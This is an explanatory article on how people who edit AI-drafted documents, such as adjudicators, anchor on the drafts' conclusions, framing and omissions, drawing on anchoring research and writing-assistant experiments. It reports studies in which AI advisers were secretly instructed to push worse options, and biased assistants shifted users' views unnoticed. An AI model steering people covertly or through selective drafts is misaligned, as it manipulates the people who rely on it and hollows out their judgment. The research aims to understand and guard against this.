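# Anchoring of human editors on the conclusions of AI-generated drafts

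## What it means to be anchored by a draft, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft almost any document, including medical notes, statistical reports and court rulings. A person then reads the draft, changes whatever seems wrong or badly put, and takes responsibility for the result. Anchoring occurs when a person's judgment ends up closer to a number, answer or text they saw first than it would otherwise have been. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly with numbers. Experiments with AI-generated text are much more recent, and they bear on how far the person who edits and signs a document still decides what it concludes.

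*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), an article by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI system still make the decisions that matter. This assumption is hardest to check for judgment calls, which are decisions where competent people can defend more than one answer. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, points out that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will not notice that the system has settled such a call, because the choice contains no mistake.

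An adjudicator here is a judge, tribunal member, hearing officer or benefit-appeal officer who decides a case and signs the ruling. A draft ruling is a text prepared for the adjudicator, with findings of fact, reasons and an outcome, which states who wins.

### An invented benefit appeal

The following case and its benefit rules are invented. A shop assistant works 38 hours a week until her employer cuts her to 20. Five weeks later she quits and claims unemployment benefit. The agency refuses, and she appeals. Under the scheme's rules, a worker who quits can receive benefits only if she had good cause, and a reasonable attempt to keep working for the employer counts towards good cause. At the hearing she testifies that before quitting she asked her manager for a transfer to a branch with full-time shifts, and that the manager refused. The employer does not dispute this, but points out that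 she could have kept working 20 hours a week. Competent adjudicators could decide this appeal either way.

An AI system with access to the file then drafts a ruling. The ruling's findings are that the employer reduced the claimant's hours, that part-time work remained, and that she resigned. Its reasons depend on whether she voluntarily left available work, and its outcome is "appeal denied". Every sentence in it is accurate, but it omits the request for a transfer.

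The adjudicator who revises this text can adopt its conclusion, its framing and its omissions. The conclusion, in this case the outcome, is the most visible of the three. The framing is the choice of which question to ask, in what terms and in what order. The same events can be described by asking "Did she voluntarily leave available work?", which makes the answer seem almost obvious, or "Did the loss of nearly half her hours give her good cause to leave?", which leaves it open. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes a similar observation about data analysis, where an analyst's choice of what to measure can alter the recommendation even when all the calculations are right. The omissions are the relevant facts, arguments or options that the draft leaves out.

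An editor can depart from a draft's conclusion but keep its framing of the question, or the reverse. An adjudicator might reverse the outcome and award benefits on the ground that 20 hours a week hardly amounts to "available work". She has still answered the draft's question, and she may never have reached the issue of good cause. Or she might remember the transfer request, write it back in, and still deny the appeal. An experiment that records only who wins would count the first ruling as fully independent of the draft, which seems wrong.

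### Anchoring by a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for the group that got the number 10, and 45 for the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

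People can also supply the anchor themselves. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward from the partial result, but not by enough.

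A common measure of the effect is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean estimate with the high anchor − mean estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved by the full distance between the two anchors. The wheel experiment, which used arbitrary numbers as anchors, gives an index of (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36, with medians in place of means.

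The index does not measure what people would have answered without an anchor. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, adds a calibration group that makes the same estimates with no anchor. The researchers set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, and can then express each anchored answer as a percentile of those estimates. Experiments with drafts need a similar group that does the task with no draft.

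Numerical anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remains large after a correction for publication bias. Results vary a great deal between studies, and the effect shrinks or disappears when people see the number but don't have to compare anything with it. That exception probably does little to protect editors, who have to read the draft and work with it. Expertise does not remove the effect either. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand for 34 months than after a demand for 12.

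The cause of anchoring is less settled, and it affects how much experiments with numbers can tell us about drafts. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes three explanations. Tversky and Kahneman's own is that people start at the anchor and, because adjusting takes effort, stop too soon. A rival explanation is that the anchor directs attention, so someone who has just considered an absurdly high price for a textbook thinks of expensive textbooks when estimating the average price. The newest is that the anchor distorts the scale people use to express a judgment, without changing how they picture the object. In support, Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon found that people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower figures for a giraffe's weight, but not for its height.

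If scale distortion fully explained anchoring, experiments with numbers would predict very little about draft rulings, since "appeal denied" is not a point on a scale. The other two accounts apply more easily to text. An adjudicator may stop editing once the draft is acceptable, before it reaches the ruling she would have written from scratch. Reading a denial may also bring to mind the parts of the file that support a denial. Both effects are plausible, but they are inferred from experiments with numbers, and only experiments with text can test them.

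### Why a draft is a richer anchor than a number

A draft ruling gives an outcome and the reasons for it in finished prose, whereas the number on the wheel came with no argument. KIberblick draws this comparison in its report on an experiment with data analysts, where it says that the AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) set an anchor and supplied ready-made arguments with it.

Rachlinski and colleagues cite evidence that anchors have less influence on people who must explain their choices, as judges often must. A draft that includes reasons may weaken this protection, because the adjudicator can satisfy the duty to give reasons without coming up with any herself.

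The wording also matters because changing it takes work. In the invented appeal, the adjudicator can agree with the draft by correcting a date and signing, but to disagree she has to replace the question, the reasoning and the outcome, and perhaps add findings. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, an answer far from the anchor took no longer to write down than one close to it.

A draft also differs from the wheel's number because it usually contains information about the case, so an adjudicator who moves towards it may be moving towards the better answer. Any movement towards the wheel's number was an error, since the number contained no information about Africa. This makes the effect of drafts much harder to interpret than the effect of random numbers.

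### Four explanations for the same signature

Suppose the adjudicator changes a few words and signs the denial. She may have read the file, weighed the transfer request against the 20 hours that remained, and found the draft's reasons persuasive.

She may instead have deferred to save effort. She has thirty appeals on her list, the draft looks competent, and she forms no view of her own on good cause. She would also have signed a competent draft that awarded benefits.

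It is also possible that she worked carefully but missed the omission. Editors tend to check each statement in a text against the record, and every statement in this draft would pass. To find the missing testimony, she has to go through the record and check whether the draft includes each relevant fact, and nothing in the draft prompts her to do that.

Or the draft may simply be right, and she would have denied the appeal anyway.

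Deference and unnoticed omissions both fall under automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, including failing to notice what it missed. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly less sensitive to difficult cancers when they used the tool. A natural interpretation is that they looked less carefully where the software had marked nothing, but six readers is a small sample, and the drop in sensitivity does not by itself establish the cause.

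The definition of anchoring used here covers persuasion, deference and unnoticed omissions, provided that the ruling would have been different without the draft. Some psychologists would reserve the word for the effect of arbitrary starting points and call the first of these simply persuasion. The three deserve different responses. Persuasion by an honest argument is part of how adjudication is supposed to work, since lawyers try to persuade judges every day. But an adjudicator who defers to the draft has not adjudicated, and one who misses an omission has adjudicated on an incomplete record.

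Asking her which of these happened is unlikely to settle the matter. In an experiment that The Transmitter also recounts, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents anchored on the prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

### Why agreement alone proves nothing

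Suppose 100 adjudicators review an AI draft denying an appeal, and 95 sign it. If 95 would also have denied the appeal from the bare file, there is no evidence that the draft changed any rulings. If only 50 would have, the draft changed at least 45. The agreement rate is 95% in both cases. A low rate can also mislead. If 60 of 100 sign a denial that only 20 would have reached unaided, the draft changed at least 40 rulings, even though many adjudicators rejected it. An agency therefore cannot tell from its acceptance rate whether its officers are exercising judgment. A better drafting system would raise that rate even if every officer judged independently.

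Researchers can rule out agreement on the merits by making the advice bad on purpose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues did this. Their 233 participants rated options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be best and three to be worse. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly 5 to 8 times.

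This approach needs a right answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the standard measures of overreliance on AI do too, because they count how often people accept wrong recommendations or override right ones. Neither outcome is wrong in the invented appeal, so there are no such errors to count.

For judgment calls, the experimenter can assign the draft's conclusion at random. The steps for the invented appeal would be these:

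1. Prepare two drafts from the same file, one denying the appeal and one allowing it, both accurate and about equally well argued.
2. For each adjudicator, flip a coin to decide which draft she receives, without telling her.
3. Let her revise and sign, and record the outcome.
4. Compare outcomes between the two groups.

Because a coin toss assigns adjudicators to the groups, those who would have denied the appeal anyway are equally likely to land in either group, as are those who are lenient, tired or distrustful of computers. A difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the drafts.

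This comparison is not possible when an AI system drafts as it normally would, because the system's own preferences are too regular. KIberblick reports that when the agent in the analysts' experiment had no assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the researchers had used it that way, nearly everyone would have received the same advice, leaving almost no one to compare them with. But randomization measures only how far a draft can move people. The damage ordinary drafts do also depends on what the system favours when left alone and on how good those preferences are.

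### Follow rate and flip rate

The lean is the option that an AI system favours in a decision, whether experimenters assigned it or it is the system's default. Two measures describe how strongly people respond to an assigned lean. The follow rate is the share of decisions in which people choose the option the AI leans toward. The flip rate is the share choosing option A when the AI leans toward A, minus the share choosing A when it leans toward B.

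The two are tied together by simple algebra. Write a for the share who choose A when the lean is A, and b for the share who choose A when the lean is B. People in the first group follow the lean when they choose A, so their follow rate is a. People in the second group follow it when they choose B, so theirs is 1 − b. Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives:

follow rate = (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2

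2 × follow rate − 1 = a − b = flip rate

The 86% follow rate that Herdagdelen and colleagues found among expert analysts thus corresponds to a flip rate of 2 × 86 − 100 = 72 percentage points. A follow rate of 50% corresponds to a flip rate of zero, which is why 50% and not 0% is the mark of a lean without influence. Some invented figures for the appeal, with denial as option A:

| Deny after a denial draft (a) | Deny after an award draft (b) | Follow rate | Flip rate |
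|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 points |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 90% | 18% | 86% | 72 points |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

In the top row the adjudicators are severe, but the drafts do not affect them. Half of their decisions match the lean by coincidence.

The same coincidence inflates every follow rate above 50%. If nobody reacts against the lean by choosing the opposite, a flip rate of 72 points means that 72% of decisions would change with the lean and 28% would stay the same either way. The coin matches half of that 28%, which adds 14 points and brings the follow rate to 86%. An 86% follow rate therefore doesn't mean that the AI determined 86% of the decisions.

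Weighting the two draft groups equally also matters. Suppose 80 adjudicators receive the denial draft, 20 receive the award draft, and all 100 deny the appeal. Pooling everyone gives a follow rate of 80%, which looks like strong influence. Averaging the two groups' rates gives (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%, and the flip rate is zero.

The flip rate is the anchoring index applied to a choice between two options. If a denial counts as 1 and an award as 0, in both the draft and the signed ruling, the two groups' mean rulings differ by a − b and the anchors differ by 1, so the index is a − b. A flip rate of 72 points is therefore an index of 0.72, twice the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. The comparison gives only a rough sense of proportion, because the wheel's number came with no arguments and the 1974 figures are medians.

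### Measuring framing and omissions

Follow rate and flip rate measure anchoring only on the conclusion. To measure anchoring on framing in the invented appeal, an experimenter would randomly give each adjudicator one of two drafts, both denying the appeal. One draft would address whether the claimant left available work, and the other whether she had good cause. Readers who do not know which draft an adjudicator received would classify each signed ruling by the question it addresses. If 70% of rulings address "available work" after the first draft and 20% after the second, the framing has a pull of 50 percentage points, regardless of whether the adjudicators granted or denied the appeal.

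To test the omission, the experimenter would use two drafts that are identical except that only one includes the sentence reporting that she asked for a transfer. The experimenter would then count how many signed rulings mention the request. Comparing the outcomes would also be worthwhile, since some adjudicators might award benefits if they see the request, and the award is what matters to the claimant. Showing that an incomplete draft is worse than none would require a third group that works from the file without a draft. Adjudicators also overlook testimony when they work without AI, and if this group leaves out the transfer request as often as the group given the incomplete draft, the draft has not made the rulings less complete.

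## Experiments with writing assistants that were given an opinion

The coin-toss design requires an AI system that experimenters can set to favour either side of a question. Researchers have built writing assistants of this kind, called opinionated assistants. Participants start from an empty page and write their own opinion while the assistant suggests how the text might continue. This task is quite different from revising a finished ruling, but participants are still assigned an assistant at random.

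### One question and two assistants

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States whether social media is good for society. Participants replied to a post on a mock-up of Reddit, a discussion site, in at least five sentences. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The researchers set the assistant to favour the view that social media is good for society in one group and the view that it is bad in the other.

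About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, grey text appeared at the cursor and grew letter by letter until it was at least two sentences long. Pressing the tab key accepted one word at a time. A hidden instruction was meant to keep the model on its assigned side. In early trials this failed with people who argued strongly for the opposite view, because the model continued in their direction, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even with both instructions, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences suggested by the model supported the assigned side, compared with 62% when the model finished a sentence that the participant had begun.

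A separate group of 500 raters then labelled each of the 9,223 sentences in the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Unaided writers argued that it is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, about 44% of sentences were favourable among writers with the favourable assistant, compared with 28% among unaided writers.

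The researchers also scored the posts on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). Each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 points, or half a standard deviation, so the two assisted groups were about 0.58 points apart. If every suggestion had supported its assigned side, the two anchors would have been 2 points apart, and dividing 0.58 by 2 gives an anchoring index of 0.29. Since the suggestions were less one-sided, the real index is somewhat higher, and probably not far from the 0.36 in the wheel of fortune experiment.

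Some of this movement comes from the assistant's own wording. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, wrote about 25% jointly with the model, and took 11.5% entirely from it. One in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the model. More than a third of all sentences contained suggested words, so the posts would have shifted even if nobody had changed their mind.

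A survey after the writing task tested whether participants' own opinions had shifted. Jakesch and colleagues delayed the question of whether social media is good for society so that participants would be less likely to connect it with the writing. Of the unaided writers, 35% said it was good, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The paper puts this shift at 0.22 standard deviations, and the opposite shift in the group with the critical assistant at 0.19. Both shifts are statistically significant but less than half the size of the effect on the posts. For a document that takes effect when somebody signs it, the effect on the text is more relevant than the effect on the writer's opinion.

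### Whether haste explains the result

Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average, which gave them a reason to accept whatever helped them finish. To test whether convenience explained the assistants' effect, the researchers compared fast and slow writers. The assistants moved the posts by 0.38 points among writers who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 points (0.34 standard deviations) among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers concluded that convenience contributed to the effect but does not account for all of it.

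This conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned writing times at random. People who disliked the suggestions and typed everything themselves would have taken longer, so slow writers would show a smaller effect even if haste played no part. Slow writers may also have spent the extra time on spelling rather than on considering the suggestions.

Keystroke logs provide better evidence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 1,291 of the same writing sessions. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds against 269. They had suggestions on screen for around 110 seconds. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the unaided writers, given their natural pauses, and got 72 seconds. They treat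 the difference of about 40 seconds as a minimum estimate of the time participants spent considering suggestions. This suggests that participants weren't simply accepting suggestions to finish the task and get paid, although two interviewees did describe coming to trust the assistant and accepting sentences before reading them to the end.

### What happened to the topics

The topics of the posts also changed, which is relevant to framing and omissions. *Reactive Writers* used language models to sort the posts and the suggestions into 20 topics. The favourable assistant mostly suggested text about topics such as global connections and access to news, while the critical one mostly suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The posts written with each assistant favoured the same topics, but less strongly. Both assisted groups also covered a narrower range of topics than the unaided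 writers.

Seeing a suggestion about loneliness strongly predicted writing about loneliness, even when the researchers excluded text that participants had accepted directly. This correlation is hard to interpret because the model bases its suggestions on what the participant has already typed, so the influence runs in both directions. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of framing because the two assistants differed in their conclusions as well as their topics. A writer persuaded to take the critical side will naturally write about bullying. Separating the effect of the topics from that of the conclusions would require assistants that favour the same answer for different reasons, which these studies didn't include.

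The interviews suggest how this happens. The researchers had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant and then watch a replay of their own session, pausing to say what they had been thinking. Many had stopped working out what they thought and had started deciding whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, and their threshold for agreement was low. One participant had meant to write mostly about the positives but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Every suggested harm was real, but the planned positives dropped out without anyone deciding to remove them. An editor can accept a true but selective draft in the same way.

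Editing did not reliably undo the assistant's influence. One participant received the sentence "overall, social media is good for society", doubted that the benefits outweighed the harms, and deleted the word "overall". The edit made the claim less sweeping but kept both the question the assistant had chosen and its answer. Another participant said the edited suggestions contained the same ideas in different words. Participants still felt in control, mainly because they knew they could change anything.

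### Writing an argument and reading it

Results from a single topic and a single survey question are weak evidence for a general claim. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported two further experiments with 2,582 participants. They preregistered both, fixing their plans before collecting data. The issues included standardized testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, participants who had used the biased assistant reported attitudes closer to its position. The effect appeared among people of all political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

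Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some participants the assistant's suggestions as static text, with no help in writing. The suggestions influenced attitudes more when they came through the assistant, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to put a biased view into their own writing.

The idea that writing in support of a view moves the writer towards it is older than language models. Jakesch and colleagues trace it to self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm attitude infer what they think from what they have done. Someone who has just written three sentences in favour of standardized tests may infer that they favour them. Even people with a settled opinion, they add, may move after being encouraged to express the opposite one. As evidence, they note that the posts leaned towards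 the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas writers gradually persuaded by good arguments should have shifted as they wrote. They also note that the assistant had the most influence on people who accepted many suggestions, but this is weak evidence because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more from it.

Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among participants in the 2026 experiments who used none of the suggested text. This finding fits the theory badly, because they cannot have inferred an opinion from sentences they never accepted. They may have been persuaded by reading the suggestions, or they may have written their own sentences on the topics the assistant had raised, as several of the interviewees in *Reactive Writers* did after rejecting a suggestion. Either way, the number of words that survive from an AI's text is a poor measure of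 its influence. An agency that compared drafts with signed rulings and found heavy rewriting could not conclude from this that its officers had been independent.

### Noticing the lean

Most participants did not notice that their assistant was biased. In the social media study, 10% of the people whose view the assistant supported said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. More than half of the second group still called it balanced. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought that it had affected their argument. Most participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments were also unaware of both the bias and its influence.

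In the 2026 experiments, some participants were warned about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others were warned afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. The failure of the later warning is less surprising, because participants had already written the paragraph and couldn't tell how much of their opinion to take back when they knew only that some of it came from a biased source. The earlier warning should have had a better chance of working, since participants could have discounted each suggestion as it appeared. They may have discounted the suggestions that looked biased and accepted the ones that merely "weren't wrong", though the experiments don't establish this. The results are evidence against relying on warnings alone as a safeguard, at least with assistants of this type.

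*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that people may keep an AI's changes to their text even when they see exactly what it changed. The study used ordinary assistants that nobody had given an opinion.

### When the writer disagrees

The averages combine people who agreed with the assistant and people who did not. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, but they could not reliably identify these people. They did not ask for opinions in advance, in case participants then felt committed to their answers. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed before the discussion. The assistants affected even those answers, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people apparently misremembered their earlier opinion.

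Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, avoided this problem in a much smaller study. They asked 14 amateur writers in India, all non-native English speakers, to watch a film and rate it out of ten before reviewing it with an assistant. The researchers had trained one version of the assistant on favourable reviews, with an average rating of 8.5, and another on hostile reviews, with an average of 2.5. They measured the gap between writer and assistant by subtracting the assistant's average from the writer's rating. The writers thought aloud as they worked.

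Writers did not notice any bias when the assistant's view was very close to their own. One said it felt like a conversation in which both sides hated the film.

When the gap was large, most writers dismissed the suggestions. Some kept the suggested sentence but reversed its meaning, writing that a film's flaw "made it all the more tiresome" where the assistant had offered "interesting". One writer, irritated by repeated praise for a mediocre film, ended up harsher than at the start. Measured by a follow rate, that writer was independent of the assistant, although the assistant had changed the review in the opposite direction from its suggestions.

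The writers who moved towards the assistant's opinion were mostly those who disagreed with it slightly. One had given a film 5 out of 10 and began with a mildly positive review. The assistant kept making hostile suggestions, and by the end the writer was convinced that the film was bad and said that the review would have been kinder without them. This writer wrongly believed that the assistant was reporting what people on the internet thought of the film. Another writer, who had the same belief and a similarly slight disagreement, toned the suggestions down and kept to the original opinion. The study had only 14 participants and its categories overlapped, so the pattern is little more than a hypothesis. It is still worrying for judgment calls, because a competent person is often close to undecided and would disagree only slightly with a draft that reached either conclusion.

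Some writers rejected a suggested opinion and kept their own conclusion, but the suggestion still influenced what they wrote about and how they framed it. One disagreed with a suggestion that the writing in a film was "pretty good" and called it weird, but would not otherwise have raised the subject at that point. Another had planned to open with the plot, but opened with a defence of the film after seeing a suggestion that called it one of the worst ever made.

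The writers were less open to influence when they already had both an idea and the words for it. They sometimes gave up their own wording for the assistant's, but the researchers never saw anyone replace an idea they had already formed with a suggested one. When writers had nothing in mind, they often accepted the assistant's suggestion.

### Where influence was uneven

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested a weaker form of assistance on beliefs that are harder to change. Their 414 participants each wrote seven very short stories on a phone, continuing openings such as a visit to the doctor. For 340 of them, the keyboard suggested up to three possible next words. For each story, the researchers set the model behind the suggestions either to follow a stereotype or to go against it, for example by suggesting that the doctor was a man or a woman.

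The two researchers' ratios convert to percentages and flip rates. The figures below give the share of characters who fit the stereotype, counting only stories that made the character's gender clear. For the two weddings, the stereotype is a spouse of the other sex.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions following the stereotype | Suggestions against it | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 87% | 91% | 58% | 33 points |
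| President | 94% | 97% | 70% | 27 points |
| Doctor | 86% | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
| Joe's spouse | 92% | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| Sherry's spouse | 85% | 89% | 59% | 30 points |

Suggestions that followed the stereotype made no significant difference in any of the five cases. Suggestions that went against it made a significant difference in every case except Joe's, but counter-stereotypical characters were never the majority, even though every relevant suggestion was counter-stereotypical. Participants overrode these suggestions much more often than those that followed the stereotype. Baumler and Daumé conclude that changing a model's suggestions only partly remedies stereotyped writing.

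The lack of effect from stereotyped suggestions is weak evidence that they don't influence writers. Among unaided writers who specify a president's gender, 94% choose a man, which leaves little room for an increase. Only 74 participants wrote unaided, so a change of a few points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Any real change of that size would come from the few writers who would otherwise have done something different. Similarly, in an appeals office where most claimants lose, drafts that favoured denial would barely change the overall denial rate, but the claimants affected would be the minority who would otherwise have won.

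The flip rates in the table are far below the 72 points for the expert analysts in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues. This may be partly because single words contain no arguments, but the tasks and the people differ too much for a firm comparison.

### Demand effects, duration and stakes

Participants sometimes guess what an experimenter hopes to find and respond accordingly. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it concerned views of social media or the use of writing assistants, so it is unlikely that cooperative participants produced the whole effect. The warnings in the 2026 experiments also support this conclusion. A warning about bias reveals much of a study's purpose, so warned participants would probably have behaved differently if the shift had come from a wish to please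 or a failure to guess the purpose. The comparison with static text is further evidence, since participants can try to please an experimenter just as easily after reading a list of arguments.

A more serious gap is that the experiments don't show how long the new attitudes last. Participants in the social media study answered the survey minutes after they finished writing, and the researchers thought the shift was probably transient. They also noted that small effects might accumulate because people use real assistants repeatedly, but a single session cannot test this. Duration is crucial for claims about public opinion. It matters much less for a signed document, which stays the same even if the signer later returns to their old opinion.

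The researchers chose social media as a topic because they wanted a question on which people had mixed views and were willing to deliberate, which favoured a positive result. The effect also appeared with the death penalty, a weightier subject. But no one's life depended on what participants wrote, and no participant had to defend a paragraph to a supervisor or an appeal court. People might read suggestions more sceptically if they did. None of these experiments varied the consequences, so they provide no estimate of how much difference that would make.

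Using paid online participants probably inflates the results somewhat. Baumler and Daumé suspect that such workers care less than ordinary users whether a suggested phrase says what they mean. Their own study offers some support, since 28.5% of the participants with suggestions triggered a warning shown to anyone who took more than 90% of a story's words from the keyboard's suggestions. But an officer with thirty appeals to finish also has reasons to hurry, so the results may be less inflated than a comparison with an ideally careful adjudicator would suggest.

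### From suggested sentences to a complete draft

These experiments show that an AI's slant can change what people write on questions with no right answer, usually without their noticing, and that people can edit a suggestion while keeping its framing. The effect of a complete draft is harder to predict, because a draft differs from a suggestion in some ways that would strengthen the effect and others that would weaken it.

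An inline suggestion disappears if the writer keeps typing and enters the text only if the writer presses a key. A draft ruling already contains the AI's sentences, so it should be a stronger anchor. Longer text probably also has more influence. Baumler and Daumé cite an earlier experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which assistants influenced opinions more when they offered whole paragraphs.

On the other hand, the suggestions arrived about a second or two after a writer paused, when people tend to be looking for their next idea. An adjudicator can read the file and reach a view before opening the draft. If she responds as the film reviewers did, she would then be harder to sway, although she might still borrow the draft's wording. An adjudicator who opens the draft first is in a worse position than the reviewers were, because she sees a complete answer before she has started to form her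 own.

A draft also states its outcome openly, in words such as "appeal denied", whereas most of the participants never realised that their assistant favoured a side. That openness might put an adjudicator on her guard, and the film reviewers did resist when the disagreement was blatant. But she could react to the outcome and still leave the choice of question unchanged, as some of the reviewers did.

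The static-text comparison does not settle the matter either, because an editor's task falls between the two conditions. Participants given static text read the arguments without having to use them, while the others built them into their own writing. An editor reads a finished argument and adopts it under her own name, perhaps after rewriting a few sentences. It is unclear whether this is enough like writing to change her opinion.

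The participants wrote from memory and personal experience rather than from a file, so no evidence obliged them to mention bullying or global connections. Their narrower range of topics suggests that an assistant's suggestions can lead writers to leave things out, but these experiments cannot show whether an editor with a hearing record to consult would notice that the draft had omitted the request for a transfer.

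## Writing with ordinary assistants that were given no opinion

Researchers told the assistants in the previous section to favour one side. Commercial assistants have no such instruction but can still favour a side. No group in these studies uses an assistant that favours the opposite side, so researchers compare people who use an assistant with people who write alone, or a model's edits to a text with the writer's own edits.

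### Essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, did both. For the first comparison, they paid 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?". They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral.

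Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 made little use of it, generating less than 40% of their text with it. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and their essays were neutral 68.9% more often, in relative terms, than those of the unaided writers. If the researchers' significance test compared the shares of neutral essays directly, its result is consistent with a rise from roughly 42% of unaided writers' essays to 71% of heavy users' essays.

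That comparison is only partly randomized. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that they split their results by this choice. Someone with no firm view about money has less reason to write the essay personally, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers sorted people into groups before analysing the essays, which kept them from picking a convenient cut-off afterwards but does not correct for this self-selection.

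Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the researchers report no such test. A rough calculation suggests the result would have been inconclusive. Suppose the light users were neutral as often as the unaided writers, at 42%. The share of neutral essays in the whole access group would then be (28 × 42% + 27 × 71%) ÷ 55, or about 56%, which is 14 points above the unaided group. With 100 participants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The randomized part of the experiment therefore doesn't establish that access to a model makes essays more neutral.

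The transcripts printed with the study show more about how a neutral essay comes about. One heavy user asked for ideas and received ten angles. The user then asked for an introduction with the thesis that money meets basic needs but cannot bring true happiness by itself, followed by paragraphs on financial stress, research into extreme wealth, and the future effects of universal basic income and AI. The model's list had included versions of all of these, so the user chose the conclusion, but from options the model had supplied. Whether the essay is neutral is also debatable, since a reader could take "necessary but not sufficient" as a qualified no.

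Light use could also affect the framing. Another participant, whom the researchers counted as a light user, wrote a draft and asked the model to improve its clarity. The model suggested, among other changes, a new conclusion saying that the question may no longer be whether money leads to happiness, but whether financial stability is essential for it. The final essay replaced the assigned question in almost exactly this way. The paper prints only the opening of the original draft, so the idea may have been the writer's own. If it came from the model, a request for clearer prose changed the question that the essay answered.

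Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. An editor's satisfaction with a finished text is therefore poor evidence that it expresses the editor's own view.

It is unclear whether the shift is usually toward neutrality. Röttger and colleagues, who also studied ordinary assistants, found that readers judged writers to be more opinionated when the writers used AI. Both results could be right, because a paragraph can sound assertive while taking both sides, and because asking a model to polish an opinion is different from asking it for ideas.

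### Asking a model to edit a finished essay

The second comparison avoids self-selection. It uses 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after getting feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and feedback to three commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), so every essay has a human revision and several machine revisions.

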